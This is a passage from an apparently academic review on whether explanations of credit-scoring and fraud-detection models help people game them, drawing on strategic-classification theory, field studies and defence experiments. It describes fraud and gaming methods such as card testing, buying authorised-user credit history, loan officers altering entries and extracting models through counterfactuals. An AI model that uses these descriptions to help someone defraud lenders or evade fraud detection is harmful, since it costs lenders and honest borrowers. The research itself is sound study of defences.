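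None of the financial experiments, including the two from 2025, compared an attacker who had explanations with an otherwise identical attacker who did not. They therefore leave open how much explanations help an attacker on credit or fraud data, and whether that advantage would survive the limits on what a fraudster controls. Researchers could test this in the simulation from *FRAUD-RLA* by running two copies of the learning program with the same cards and the same number of attempts, and giving only one of them the SHAP values for each refused payment. A third copy could receive SHAP values in shuffled order, to check that any benefit came from their content.

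The first few hundred attempts would matter most in such a test, because even if both programs eventually did equally well, the explanations could have let the attacker use many fewer stolen cards. That might matter little to a criminal who tests thousands of cards, but it could decide whether someone with only five succeeds at all.

### What an insider could pass on

Outside a laboratory, a card fraudster normally doesn't have access to a model's SHAP values. To use them in an attack, she would need a dishonest analyst, a stolen login or a leaked case file.

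An attacker who saw the analyst's screen would learn things that a refusal doesn't reveal. The screen shows inputs that outsiders can't observe, such as a terminal's recent record, and how much each one raised the score. It may also indicate what reviewers look at, since an analyst working from a ranked list will probably start at the top. The attacks by Ballet and colleagues and by Cartella and colleagues rely on estimates of the reviewer's attention, which a case file with the analyst's notes could replace with facts.

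The ranked list of SHAP values also makes it harder for attackers to alter fields that matter to the model but that staff seldom check, because it draws attention to such a field whenever it contributes heavily to an alert. This protects the bank only if the altered payment triggers an alert, since analysts don't see payments that score below the cut-off.

How much the attributions help an insider depends on what else the insider can do. An analyst with the power to release a payment can approve the fraud without knowing why the model flagged it. Someone who can see the model's rules and cut-off may also gain little from SHAP values. They would be more useful to an outsider who obtained a batch of old case files and had no other access. But those files would cover only payments that the model had flagged, and they would become less useful each time the bank retrained the model.

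Lending is different because the applicant legally receives an explanation in her decline letter. If the letter names something she reports herself, such as her income, she can enter a false figure on the next application, but Ballet and colleagues would expect a loan officer to check that figure first.

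## Economic models of applicants who respond to explanations

A declined applicant who knows how to change the lender's decision still has to decide whether the change is worth the money and effort. Strategic classification is the study of this choice and of how a lender should set its rules in anticipation of it. The models are mostly theoretical, but they show when an explanation leads applicants to game a score rather than become better borrowers.

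### The applicant's choice and the lender's reply

In the standard model, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out in *Strategic Classification*, the lender moves first and publishes a rule f, equal to 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with inputs x then picks the new inputs x′ that maximise

$$V f(x') - c(x, x').$$

The loan is worth V to the applicant, and changing x to x′ costs her c(x, x′). She therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins approval, provided it costs less than V. The lender knows the costs, predicts how all applicants will respond, and chooses the rule that gives the most correct decisions after they do.

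The scorecard applicant needs 80 more points. Suppose the loan is worth £500 to her. She can cut her utilisation from 45% to 5% by paying off £4,000 from her earnings, which costs her the equivalent of £400 in overtime and postponed spending. Or she can pay £250 to someone with an old card to add her to the account, so that her file shows 8 more years of history. Suppose also the lender earns £300 if she repays and loses £2,000 if she defaults. Her chance of default is 20%, or 10% if she pays off the £4,000.

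| What the lender reveals | What she does | Her net gain | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | £0 | £0 |
| The whole scorecard | Buys the added account | £250 | −£160 |
| Only that 5% utilisation would be enough | Pays off the debt from earnings | £100 | £70 |
| The same, but a cousin will lend her £4,000 for a week for £50 | Borrows from the cousin | £450 | −£160 |

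A full explanation leads the applicant to change her credit history, which is easier than changing her utilisation but does not improve her ability to repay. Revealing only utilisation leaves both her and the lender better off than revealing nothing, unless she can easily fake that too. A counterfactual explanation is naturally this narrow, but an American list of principal reasons could hardly omit credit history, because it is her top reason.

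The lender can also change the rule. Suppose the added account is the only change anyone can make, and nobody can buy more than one. If the lender raises the cut-off from 520 to 600, applicants who honestly score below 520 can no longer reach it, and those who honestly score between 520 and 599 must buy the account to reach it. The lender's decisions are again as accurate as they were before anyone gamed the score, but some good borrowers have paid £250 each for a loan they already deserved. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes earlier research on this "social burden" on qualified applicants.

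### Gaming and improvement

Length of credit history and utilisation may predict repayment equally well in the lender's data, but changing them has different effects. People with long histories probably repay more often because they have years of experience in managing debt. An applicant who buys another person's account lengthens her recorded history without gaining that experience, so the purchase is gaming. Paying off debt counts as improvement because it leaves her more money each month for repayments, which plausibly causes her to repay more reliably.

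The cousin's loan shows that the distinction applies to actions as well as inputs. A lender that sees only the credit file can't tell borrowed money from earnings. Its past records may not help either, because they come from people who weren't trying to reach 5%.

Hardt and colleagues avoid the problem by judging the lender's decisions against each applicant's original inputs, which in effect treats every change as gaming. This suits the added account, but it does not count in the lender's favor when an explanation helps a bad risk become a good one.

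### Choosing which counterfactuals to give

*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) assumes the opposite, that anyone who reaches a new set of inputs repays as often as the people who already had them, so every change counts as improvement. The lender in this model keeps its rule secret and gives each declined applicant one counterfactual from a set of at most k, which she follows if approval is worth the change to her. The lender chooses the counterfactual with the highest repayment rate among those she would follow, even if another would be easier for her. The limit of k is meant to stop anyone from extracting the whole policy by applying under many identities.

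Finding the best set of counterfactuals is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the counterfactual that raises expected profit the most. Because each addition is worth less as the set grows, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible profit.

The lender can also choose its approval policy together with the counterfactuals. A randomised version of the greedy method then guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, of the optimum. This policy turns down some applicants who are already profitable, because a refusal with the right explanation will make them more profitable. On the scorecard, the lender might decline someone with 525 points and 30% utilisation and tell her that it approves people like her at 10%. She would make the effort to improve, and the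 lender would earn more from her, even though she already qualified for the loan under the old rule.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018 and on credit card repayment data. They sorted the LendingClub borrowers into 400 profiles and allowed 20 counterfactuals. Both methods earned the simulated lender more than giving no explanations or giving the counterfactuals easiest for applicants to reach. Choosing the policy along with the explanations helped most in the card data, where applicants can't undo some inputs, such as past overdue payments.

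They also let explanations leak, so that an applicant sometimes saw a second counterfactual meant for someone else and followed whichever benefited her more. The lender kept a significant advantage even when leaks were common. This is somewhat reassuring about applicants who compare letters, but they didn't test whether someone could use the letters to copy the model.

These profits depend on the assumption that every change is an improvement. If borrowers with 14 years of history have the best repayment record, the method may recommend 14 years to the scorecard applicant, who can reach that only by buying the account. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that repayment rates may shift once people respond, and cite an argument that telling gaming from improvement requires knowing the full causal relations between the inputs and repayment. The LendingClub data also covers only accepted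 loans, so it leaves out the declined applicants whom the explanations are supposed to help.

### Explanations that mislead honest applicants

An explanation can also lead an applicant to waste her money. Suppose the scorecard gave no extra points for reducing utilisation below 20%. LIME, fitted to small changes around her current 45%, would show a gain of 2 points for each percentage point of reduction. She would pay £400 to reach 5%, expecting 80 points, but would get only 50, and the lender would decline her again.

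Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) study this in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*. They call a response non-harmful if it leaves the applicant at least as well off as doing nothing. Suppose she sees a simplified model s instead of the true score g, and trusts it. For her response to be non-harmful whatever her costs are, s must satisfy

$$s(x') - s(x) \le g(x') - g(x)$$

for every x′ that would raise her true score. In other words, the explanation must never exaggerate what she would gain. LIME and SHAP give no such guarantee. In a simulation with 100 people, one input and a curved score, LIME led 95% of them to make themselves worse off.

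Vo and colleagues propose explanations that recommend a specific change and state the score it would bring, a category that includes counterfactuals. An applicant who follows the recommendation only when it is worth the cost can't end up worse off. They also prove that such recommendations can produce any set of non-harmful responses that other explanations could produce, but a lender that can't tell apart applicants with different costs may not know which recommendation to give.

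"Non-harmful" refers only to the applicant. Buying the added account is non-harmful because it leaves her £250 better off, whatever the lender loses. The recommendation also gives an attacker a reliable fact about the model, but the recommendation doesn't have to lie on the decision boundary. If the lender recommended 2% utilisation, the applicant would pay £430 for a loan worth £500 and still gain, while an attacker would not learn that 5% was enough. This protection would require £30 of extra effort from an honest applicant.

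On the German Credit dataset, Vo and colleagues trained the model and the recommendations together. This raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed methods of generating counterfactuals. About 84% of the simulated applicants followed the advice. The experiment used a regression fitted to the original data to determine applicants' outcomes after they changed their inputs, so it can't detect gaming either.

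### When a lender gains by revealing its inputs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, ask whether a firm can profit from transparency even when people game whatever it reveals. Their model is about hiring, but in the dissertation *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (2024), which includes a version of the work, Wang argues that the results also apply to lending. The firm uses one input that improves performance and is hard to change, and another that only correlates with ability and is very easy to change. People know about the first but can identify the second only if the firm reveals it.

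In an invented lending example, half of 100 applicants are reliable, and each applicant values a loan at £100. The lender earns £50 on a reliable borrower and loses £100 on an unreliable one, and either result improves by £50 if the borrower has first cleared her debts. Clearing debts costs reliable applicants less. An input that the lender keeps secret marks 80% of the reliable applicants and 20% of the unreliable ones. Once the lender reveals this input, everyone fakes it and it becomes useless.

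| Cost of clearing debts (reliable / unreliable) | Who clears them under secrecy | Who clears them after disclosure | Lender's profit, secrecy → disclosure | Applicants' total gain, secrecy → disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 / £120 | Nobody | The reliable | £1,000 → £5,000 | £5,000 → £2,000 |
| £50 / £90 | Nobody | Everyone | £1,000 → £2,500 | £5,000 → £3,000 |
| £110 / £130 | Nobody | Nobody | £1,000 → £0 | £5,000 → £0 |
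| £10 / £15 | Everyone | Everyone | £3,500 → £2,500 | £3,750 → £8,750 |

In the first row, a reliable applicant has an 80% chance of approval under secrecy, so clearing her debts would gain her at most £20 on average and isn't worth £60. After disclosure, clearing them is the only way she can show that she is reliable. The lender can identify every reliable applicant and gets borrowers with less debt, but the applicants bear the cost. In the second row, the lender can't separate the two groups and gains only because clearing debts makes everyone a better risk. If this effect were worth £30 per borrower instead of £50, the lender would earn more under secrecy. When clearing debts is too expensive for anyone, disclosure removes the lender's only useful signal, and the lender stops lending.

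These results require the firm to reveal only which inputs it uses, roughly as an American decline letter does. Wang finds that a firm that also publishes the full rule and commits to it does at least as well, sometimes at the applicants' expense.

The argument therefore shows that gaming doesn't always make disclosure a bad idea for lenders. It doesn't show that disclosure usually benefits them, since that depends on costs few lenders have measured. The comparison also assumes that outsiders don't know the secret input until the lender reveals it. If brokers have already identified it from refusals, the lender has lost part of the benefit of secrecy.

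### What secrecy costs

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from decisions. They accept that some classifiers may perform well only if kept secret.

Applicants can also respond to a secret rule by guessing what it is. The scorecard applicant might assume that 20% utilisation was enough, spend £250 to reach it, and score 490. An applicant with a knowledgeable broker could buy the added account and be approved. The rule would then favour well-advised applicants over those who are good risks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* mentions a related model in which people learn different versions of the rule from their own group.

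The same paper's main argument is that a firm that hides its decision rule makes it harder to predict how applicants will respond. A lender that publishes its rule can at least predict which changes applicants will find worth making. If the rule is hidden and applicants act on different guesses about it, the lender has to predict those guesses too.

Another drawback of keeping approval odds secret is that people apply to the wrong lenders. In a separate model of two competing lenders, Wang finds that borrowers do best when both offer personalised approval odds and worst when neither does. Competition can lead one lender to withhold the odds, but forcing both to disclose them doesn't necessarily help borrowers.

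### Known costs, rational applicants and a fixed model

The lender's best response is only as good as its estimate of what applicants must pay to raise their scores. If the lender raises the cut-off to 600 because added accounts cost £250, and the price then rises above £500, nobody will buy one. The lender will then decline every good borrower who scores between 520 and 599.

Hardt and colleagues' method efficiently computes a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of inputs has a price and the applicant pays the difference. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises this assumption as unrealistic because it implies that, between any two sets of inputs, moving in at least one direction is free. In the scorecard, neither direction is free: moving from 14 years and 45% utilisation to 6 years and 5% costs £400, and moving back costs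 £250. For general costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, the method still beat a standard classifier when its cost estimates were quite inaccurate, but spammers' costs are weak evidence about borrowers' costs.

All of these experiments use simulated applicants who weigh costs against benefits correctly. Real applicants may not understand the letter, may be unable to raise £400, or may not want to cheat. Vo and colleagues also assume that an applicant who rejects the recommendation does nothing else. That may be true of a cautious borrower, but an attacker would use the recommendation as a starting point and try something cheaper.

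Lenders also retrain their models as applicants adapt. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner that encounters people one at a time and updates its rule after each. It measures the learner's regret, which is its total losses minus those of the best single rule it could have used throughout, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) adds people who return and plan ahead. A single borrower has little reason to do this, but a broker with hundreds of clients might accept some refusals now if they would shift the lender's next model in its clients' favor.

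## What borrowers, loan officers and card fraudsters have done in practice

Real people, unlike the simulated applicants in economic models, have to rely on hearsay and on what they learned from their last attempt. Evidence of how they behave comes from a field experiment in Kenya, a European bank's computer logs, the American trade in other people's credit histories, and routinely declined card payments.

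### Kenyan phone users who saw the rule

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders and gave it to 1,557 people in Nairobi. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, the app paid people according to what it predicted about them from their calls and texts.

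In the experiment reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), participants learned in a typical week that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a high income. Some participants, chosen at random, learned nothing more. Others also saw the rule that set the payment, with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. An example rule in the online appendix starts at 200 shillings and adds 5 for every 10 calls made. It subtracts 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent, and another for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening. Participants who saw the rule had far more information than an applicant gets from a decline letter, and closer to what a published scorecard with a simulator would provide.

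Making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change a participant made to get a larger payment was gaming. The researchers compared the payment each person received with the payment they should have received, given their actual income or whatever else the app was trying to predict. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

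| Rule | What the app guessed | Error, rule undisclosed | Error, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All characteristics | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | All characteristics | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Ordinary | Income only | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Manipulation-resistant | Income only | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rules' error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). With rules built to resist manipulation, the error after disclosure was 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed ordinary rules (standard error 4.2 points). In an earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, this figure was about 8%. Both figures include the benefit of switching to a better rule. Disclosure raised the resistant rules' own error by about 11%.

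It would be wrong to carry the 23% over to lending, though.

For income, the characteristic closest to a lender's concerns, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by only 13 cents, well within the margin of error. The app also guessed things such as how many texts people had sent in an earlier week, and texts are very easy to fake. The rules also predicted little to begin with, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A more accurate lender's model would put more weight on its inputs, so gaming could harm it more.

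The experiment offered similar people the same rewards with and without the explanation, a baseline that most attack papers lack. When participants saw the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they didn't. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but people who had to guess seem to have guessed badly. For instance, the income rule rewarded calls and penalised texts. Participants who hadn't seen it made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts than usual, although neither change was statistically significant.

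Here the explanation made a large difference, partly because participants had little chance to learn by trial and error. They usually faced a different challenge each week and found out what they had earned only after it ended. A declined loan applicant is in much the same position.

### How the manipulation-resistant rules work

To build the resistant rules, Björkegren and colleagues needed to know how hard each kind of phone use is to fake. They recorded people's ordinary behaviour in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they paid randomly chosen participants for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and measured how much that behaviour changed.

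Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs a person ½cd², so each extra text costs more than the one before. If the rule pays β per text, the person does best by sending β/c extra texts. Measured in cents, c was about 0.035 for an outgoing text and 0.48 for an outgoing call, so a payment of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts or 2 extra calls.

For a single behaviour, the resistant rule is the pair of numbers α and β that minimises

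$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[y_i - \alpha - \beta\Bigl(x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\Bigr)\Bigr]^2.$$

Here yᵢ is the right payment for person i, xᵢ is her ordinary behaviour and cᵢ is how hard it is for her to change it. An ordinary rule leaves out β/cᵢ, which amounts to assuming that nobody will change their behaviour in response to the rule. The payer can't know how hard change is for each new person, so the method averages over the range found among the participants.

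Faking a behaviour does damage mainly when some people find it easier than others. If every participant sent exactly 29 extra texts, the payer could subtract a constant and lose no accuracy. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. If the first person sends 40 extra texts and the second sends 20, a rule that pays a cent per text will pay the first person 20 cents more only because they find faking easier.

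The resistant rule for income therefore cut the weight on outgoing texts to about a quarter of its ordinary value and dropped incoming texts. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake. Excluding every input that people can fake would have lost useful information, and in some of the researchers' simulations it made predictions worse.

Firms more often keep a rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with settings chosen to show how badly it can go. Each retrained rule looked accurate on the previous round's data, then failed when people responded to it. The rules alternated between giving the easiest input to fake a lot of weight and giving it very little. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the resistant rule after about four rounds, but then began to perform worse.

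A lender that wanted a rule resistant to gaming would need to know how hard gaming is for its own applicants. Most people apply for a given loan once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks. According to the 2026 appendix, the method can work with one observation per person, but the estimates are noisier. Asking people is cheaper and less reliable. When 171 respondents predicted how Kenyans would react to the incentives, their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty, and they generally thought faking was easier than it was. Björkegren and colleagues also suggest using market prices, which a lender could do wherever someone openly sells a way to improve a credit score.

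### Loan officers with another try

Loan officers at a large European bank could change an entry and see the new result at once, which the Kenyan participants couldn't do. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could alter the details and request another rating.

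The loan officers had good reason to do so, since their bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank's official systems kept only the last set of entries. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but the officers generally didn't know this, and the bank had rarely used it.

In one case from May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system returned a failing score of 12. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing score of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

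The bank had tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, and the extra attempts moved with it.

| Period | Cut-off | Average attempts, first rating at the cut-off | Average attempts, first rating one notch worse | Defaults at the cut-off rating, one or two attempts | Defaults at the cut-off rating, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
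| January 2009–June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Officers may sometimes have been correcting honest mistakes, but the defaults that Berg and colleagues counted in the 12 months after each loan suggest that many of the changes were not honest. Honest corrections should have made a loan that took four attempts to reach a rating of 11 about as safe as one that got there on the first, but such loans defaulted more often, although the difference was statistically significant only at the cut-off. The first rating also predicted default, while the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. Default was more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced an applicant's debts or expenses. Officers would have needed documents to add income or assets, but they could simply leave out a debt.

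In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They find manipulation by many loan officers, with low performers doing more of it towards the end of the year.

These officers learned by trial and error, using the rating but no feature attributions. After the cut-off changed, they made fewer than two further attempts on average at an application that had just missed it, so SHAP values could hardly have saved them much time. SHAP values might have helped with applications the officers gave up on, by showing which figure to change. But much of the rating came from an outside credit score and the customer's record at the bank, which officers couldn't alter however well they understood the model.

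### Renting a stranger's credit history

Americans can pay for a longer credit history. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve staff study, explains the rule that makes this possible. A cardholder can name someone else as an authorised user, who may spend on the account without being legally liable for the debt. Regulation B, which also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, requires them to consider such accounts when the authorised user is the cardholder's spouse.

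The regulation is meant to let spouses benefit from accounts they share. But card issuers generally report all authorised users to the credit bureaus without identifying which are spouses. As Avery and colleagues point out, the people who build credit scores therefore can't tell a spouse from a stranger, and in effect have to treat both in much the same way. The journal version of *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013) describes the practice that grew out of this, known as piggybacking, in which consumers pay to join established accounts and may get credit they wouldn't otherwise have qualified for.

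The scorecard applicant could gain 8 years of credit history by piggybacking, which means being added to someone else's account, and so raise the score from 440 to the cut-off of 520. A woman whose husband added her to his account ten years ago might have an identical credit file, and she may well have helped to pay the bills.

Piggybacking relies on public knowledge. People can know that a long credit history helps without access to a lender's model, and advice on raising a score is widely available. Björkegren and colleagues reported in a 2020 paper that a quick search suggested more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". An applicant whose decline letter lists "length of credit history" learns a little more, because she now knows that her history counted against her at that lender.

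A borrower who knows only the name of the factor can't tell how many years of history she needs. If she buys an account that adds only 7 years, she'll score 510 and waste her money. A counterfactual explanation showing that 14 years would have been enough would prevent that mistake. For this kind of gaming, the threshold would therefore be most of the extra information leaked, since the name of the factor is already common knowledge.

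Keeping the model secret does little to stop piggybacking. The lender could give less weight to credit history, but this would penalise people who earned theirs honestly. The lender can at least use the price of an added account to estimate what piggybacking costs, and it needs that estimate to design a rule that resists manipulation.

### Card testing and vague refusals

Card thieves also learn by trial. In card testing, they try stolen card numbers, often with small payments, to find out which ones still work. They don't need an explanation or a copy of the fraud model to do this, and they may not care how the model works. When a card is refused, they can move on to the next one, whereas the attackers in most laboratory experiments on evasion start with one payment and keep adjusting it.

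A card fraudster can learn something even from a refused payment if the refusal comes with a reason. "Insufficient funds" implies that the account is open and that a smaller payment might succeed. Suppose she tries 1,000 card numbers, of which 200 are approved and another 100 fail for lack of funds. If every refusal looks the same, she knows of 200 usable cards. Stated reasons would raise that number to 300, although she would learn nothing about the fraud model.

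A decline marked "suspected fraud" would tell a card fraudster that the model blocked the payment and that the card itself may still work. She could then change the payment and try again. As described in the first section, Stripe instructs merchants to present suspected fraud as a generic decline, so that the person at the checkout doesn't learn this.

When a bank blocks a genuine purchase without giving a clear reason, the customer doesn't know whether to try again, use another card or call the bank. The bank can at least explain the block after checking the customer's identity, and a thief would find that harder to exploit.

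Stripe's instruction shows that a large payments company takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the generic message prevents. A processor could estimate this by showing specific reasons for a random sample of refusals and comparing later fraud on those cards with later fraud on the rest. It would have to accept some additional fraud during the test.

### Leaked rules, deciphered rules and attacks that leave no trace

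Outside experiments, people have exploited both rules they were shown and rules they worked out for themselves. In Colombia, for example, people manipulated an eligibility rule for social benefits after local officials learned it, according to research by Camacho and Conover that Björkegren and colleagues cite. The amount involved was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were anecdotes of families borrowing and lending children. The officials had the whole rule, as a bank's validators do, so the case is better evidence about leaks from insiders than about letters to applicants.

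An example of the second kind comes from digital lending in Africa. In the 2025 paper, Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards. He worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. He did this without explanations, though they might have shortened his months of study.

None of the people gaming the system in these cases used SHAP values, LIME weights or a counterfactual. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they would be hard to recognise. A fraudulent application shows which figures the applicant changed but not how she chose them. If she read her own decline letter first, there would be no record of it. If a dishonest analyst described a screen to her over the phone, the bank's records would show only that the analyst had opened a case,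 which is a normal part of the job.

Cheating can stay largely hidden even when it happens on a bank's own computers, as it did at the European bank. The bank's official records held one plausible set of figures for each loan, and the earlier attempts survived only in a system that hardly anyone used. The resulting losses looked like ordinary defaults and took months to appear. A lender that discovered such an attack might also keep quiet, since publicity could embarrass it and encourage imitators.

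## Tests of defences that restrict the explanation

Attacks that use explanations leave few traces, so nearly all the evidence about stopping them comes from laboratory tests. The simplest defences don't change the model, but restrict what the firm releases or who receives it. They also withhold information from honest readers, and researchers have measured this loss less carefully than the protection.

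### Coarser explanations

If the lender rounds the scorecard's SHAP values to the nearest 10, each value is off by at most 5, and the difference between two applicants' values is off by at most 10. If the applicants' utilisation differs by 15 percentage points, the attacker's estimate of the utilisation weight could be wrong by 0.67, about a third of the true weight of 2. If she finds two applicants whose utilisation differs by 90 points, the error can't exceed 0.11. Rounding makes her look for more varied reports but doesn't stop her. Honest readers lose little information, because only small contributions are rounded to zero.

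Rounding predictions seems to be just as weak a defence. In *ES Attack* (2020), the attacker copied image classifiers by sending them synthetic pictures. When the service rounded its probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three datasets and rose on the fourth. Returning only the highest probabilities cut the copy's accuracy from 81% to 70% on colour photographs but raised it slightly on two other datasets.

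Leaving out the numbers altogether protects much more, since even a ranked list of reasons carries only a fraction of the information in a list of SHAP values. But the applicant then can't tell a factor that lowered her score by 40 points from one that lowered it by 15. Withholding only LIME's bin edges had no lasting effect, because attackers could compute their own.

A lender could give fewer counterfactuals. Offering several is meant to increase trust, but it gave Aïvodji and colleagues more faithful copies of the model. However, an applicant who is told only "5% utilisation" and doesn't have the £4,000 to reach it learns nothing she can use. Another counterfactual, 20% utilisation with no recent applications, would require £2,500 and some waiting. The lender could ask which figures she can change and then give one counterfactual that fits. This would be risky on a prediction service with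 unlimited queries, because the attack that copies decision trees exactly relies on being able to limit what a counterfactual may change.

### Noise on feature attributions

A firm can also add random noise to each SHAP value. If the noise on the scorecard has a standard deviation of 20 points, an attacker who estimates the utilisation weight from two reports whose utilisation differs by 15 percentage points gets a standard error of 1.9, almost as large as the weight. With 100 such pairs, the error falls to 0.19. The attacker therefore needs about 200 reports instead of two, which would stop someone collecting other people's case files but hardly hinder a customer of a prediction service.

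Honest readers get only one report. The first applicant's true values are −40 for history and −30 for utilisation, and this much noise gives a 36% chance that they appear in the wrong order in her report. An American lender that chose its principal reasons from noisy values could easily name the wrong ones, which Regulation B doesn't allow.

Oksuz and colleagues describe how Anli Yan and colleagues tested perturbed explanations as a defence. The attacker generated her own images and trained a copy to match the target model's predictions and explanations. The defender altered the explanations with a method borrowed from evasion attacks, which shifts every value by the same small amount in a chosen direction. This changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR10.

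Oksuz and colleagues take this as a sign that a visible perturbation can leave enough structure in the explanations to copy the model. The copy may also have learned mostly from the predictions, in which case even removing the explanations would have changed little. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require running the same attack without explanations. Either way, the result concerns one simple perturbation on images and provides little evidence about stronger noise on payment data.

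*XRand* (2022) randomly replaces some of the features at the top of the list with others, instead of blurring their values. It uses differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one protected item changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. XRand sets the replacement probabilities so that the altered explanation still describes the model as well as possible.

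The method targets backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden pattern in the training data and uses explanations to choose the features that carry it. Oksuz and colleagues note that nobody has validated it against model copying. There is reason to doubt that it would help there, because Magara and colleagues found that SHAP's ranking was no better on average than a random choice. If the attacker doesn't need the ranking, hiding it would make the explanation less useful to the analyst without hindering the attack.

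### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) put the noise into the software that produces counterfactuals. They used the Give Me Some Credit data, the anonymised card payments that Fok and colleagues also used, and Californian house prices. A neural network called a generator learned to alter a record so that the target's decision changed while the record still looked real. For the private version, the researchers limited how much any one training record could change the generator at each training step, and added noise to every step.

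The attacker knew nothing about the data and submitted up to 1,000 records made of random numbers. She trained her copy to imitate the target's probabilities. On the Give Me Some Credit data, her copy reached 82% fidelity after 50 queries with ordinary counterfactuals, but needed more than 1,000 queries to reach 80% without them. Because the same attack ran with and without counterfactuals, the gap in fidelity, up to 27 percentage points, measures the leakage they added.

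Private counterfactuals removed most of that gap. The fidelity ranges below run from the smallest number of queries to the largest.

| Data | Fidelity without counterfactuals | Fidelity with private counterfactuals | Average rise in probability of the desired outcome, ordinary → private | Total change to the record, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–79% | 60–83% | 0.24 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 17.0 |
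| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 0.70 → 0.45 | 35.3 → 10.5 |
| House prices | 59–75% | 59–68% | 0.63 → 0.68 | 3.9 → 1.0 |

The added leakage might be smaller for an attacker who already has customer data. On the credit data, the ordinary counterfactuals looked much more realistic than the random queries, so they may have given the attacker realistic records as well as information about the boundary. The realistic records can't be the whole explanation, because on the card payment data the counterfactuals were hardly more realistic than the queries and still helped the attacker a great deal.

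The fidelity figures are hard to interpret. Fraud was so rare in the card payments that a copy labelling every payment legitimate would agree with any sensible fraud model more than 99% of the time. The attack's best reported fidelity was about 90%, so either the test cases had a very different mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments, or the copy agreed with the model less often than this trivial one would.

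Private counterfactuals could serve applicants badly. On the credit data, they raised the probability of the desired outcome by only 12 percentage points on average, half as much as ordinary ones. Many of them probably didn't change the decision at all, so an applicant who followed one could spend money and still be refused. That might also be why they helped the attacker so little, because a suggestion that stays on the same side of the decision boundary doesn't show where the boundary is. The house-price data don't fit this pattern, though, because the private counterfactuals moved those predictions slightly more than the ordinary ones did, yet often left the attacker worse off than having none. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured these effects on random records, so the effect on real applicants is unknown.

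Differential privacy here protects individual training records, not the decision boundary. The drop in fidelity is therefore a side effect observed with this attack, and a different attack might avoid it.

### Faithful Defense

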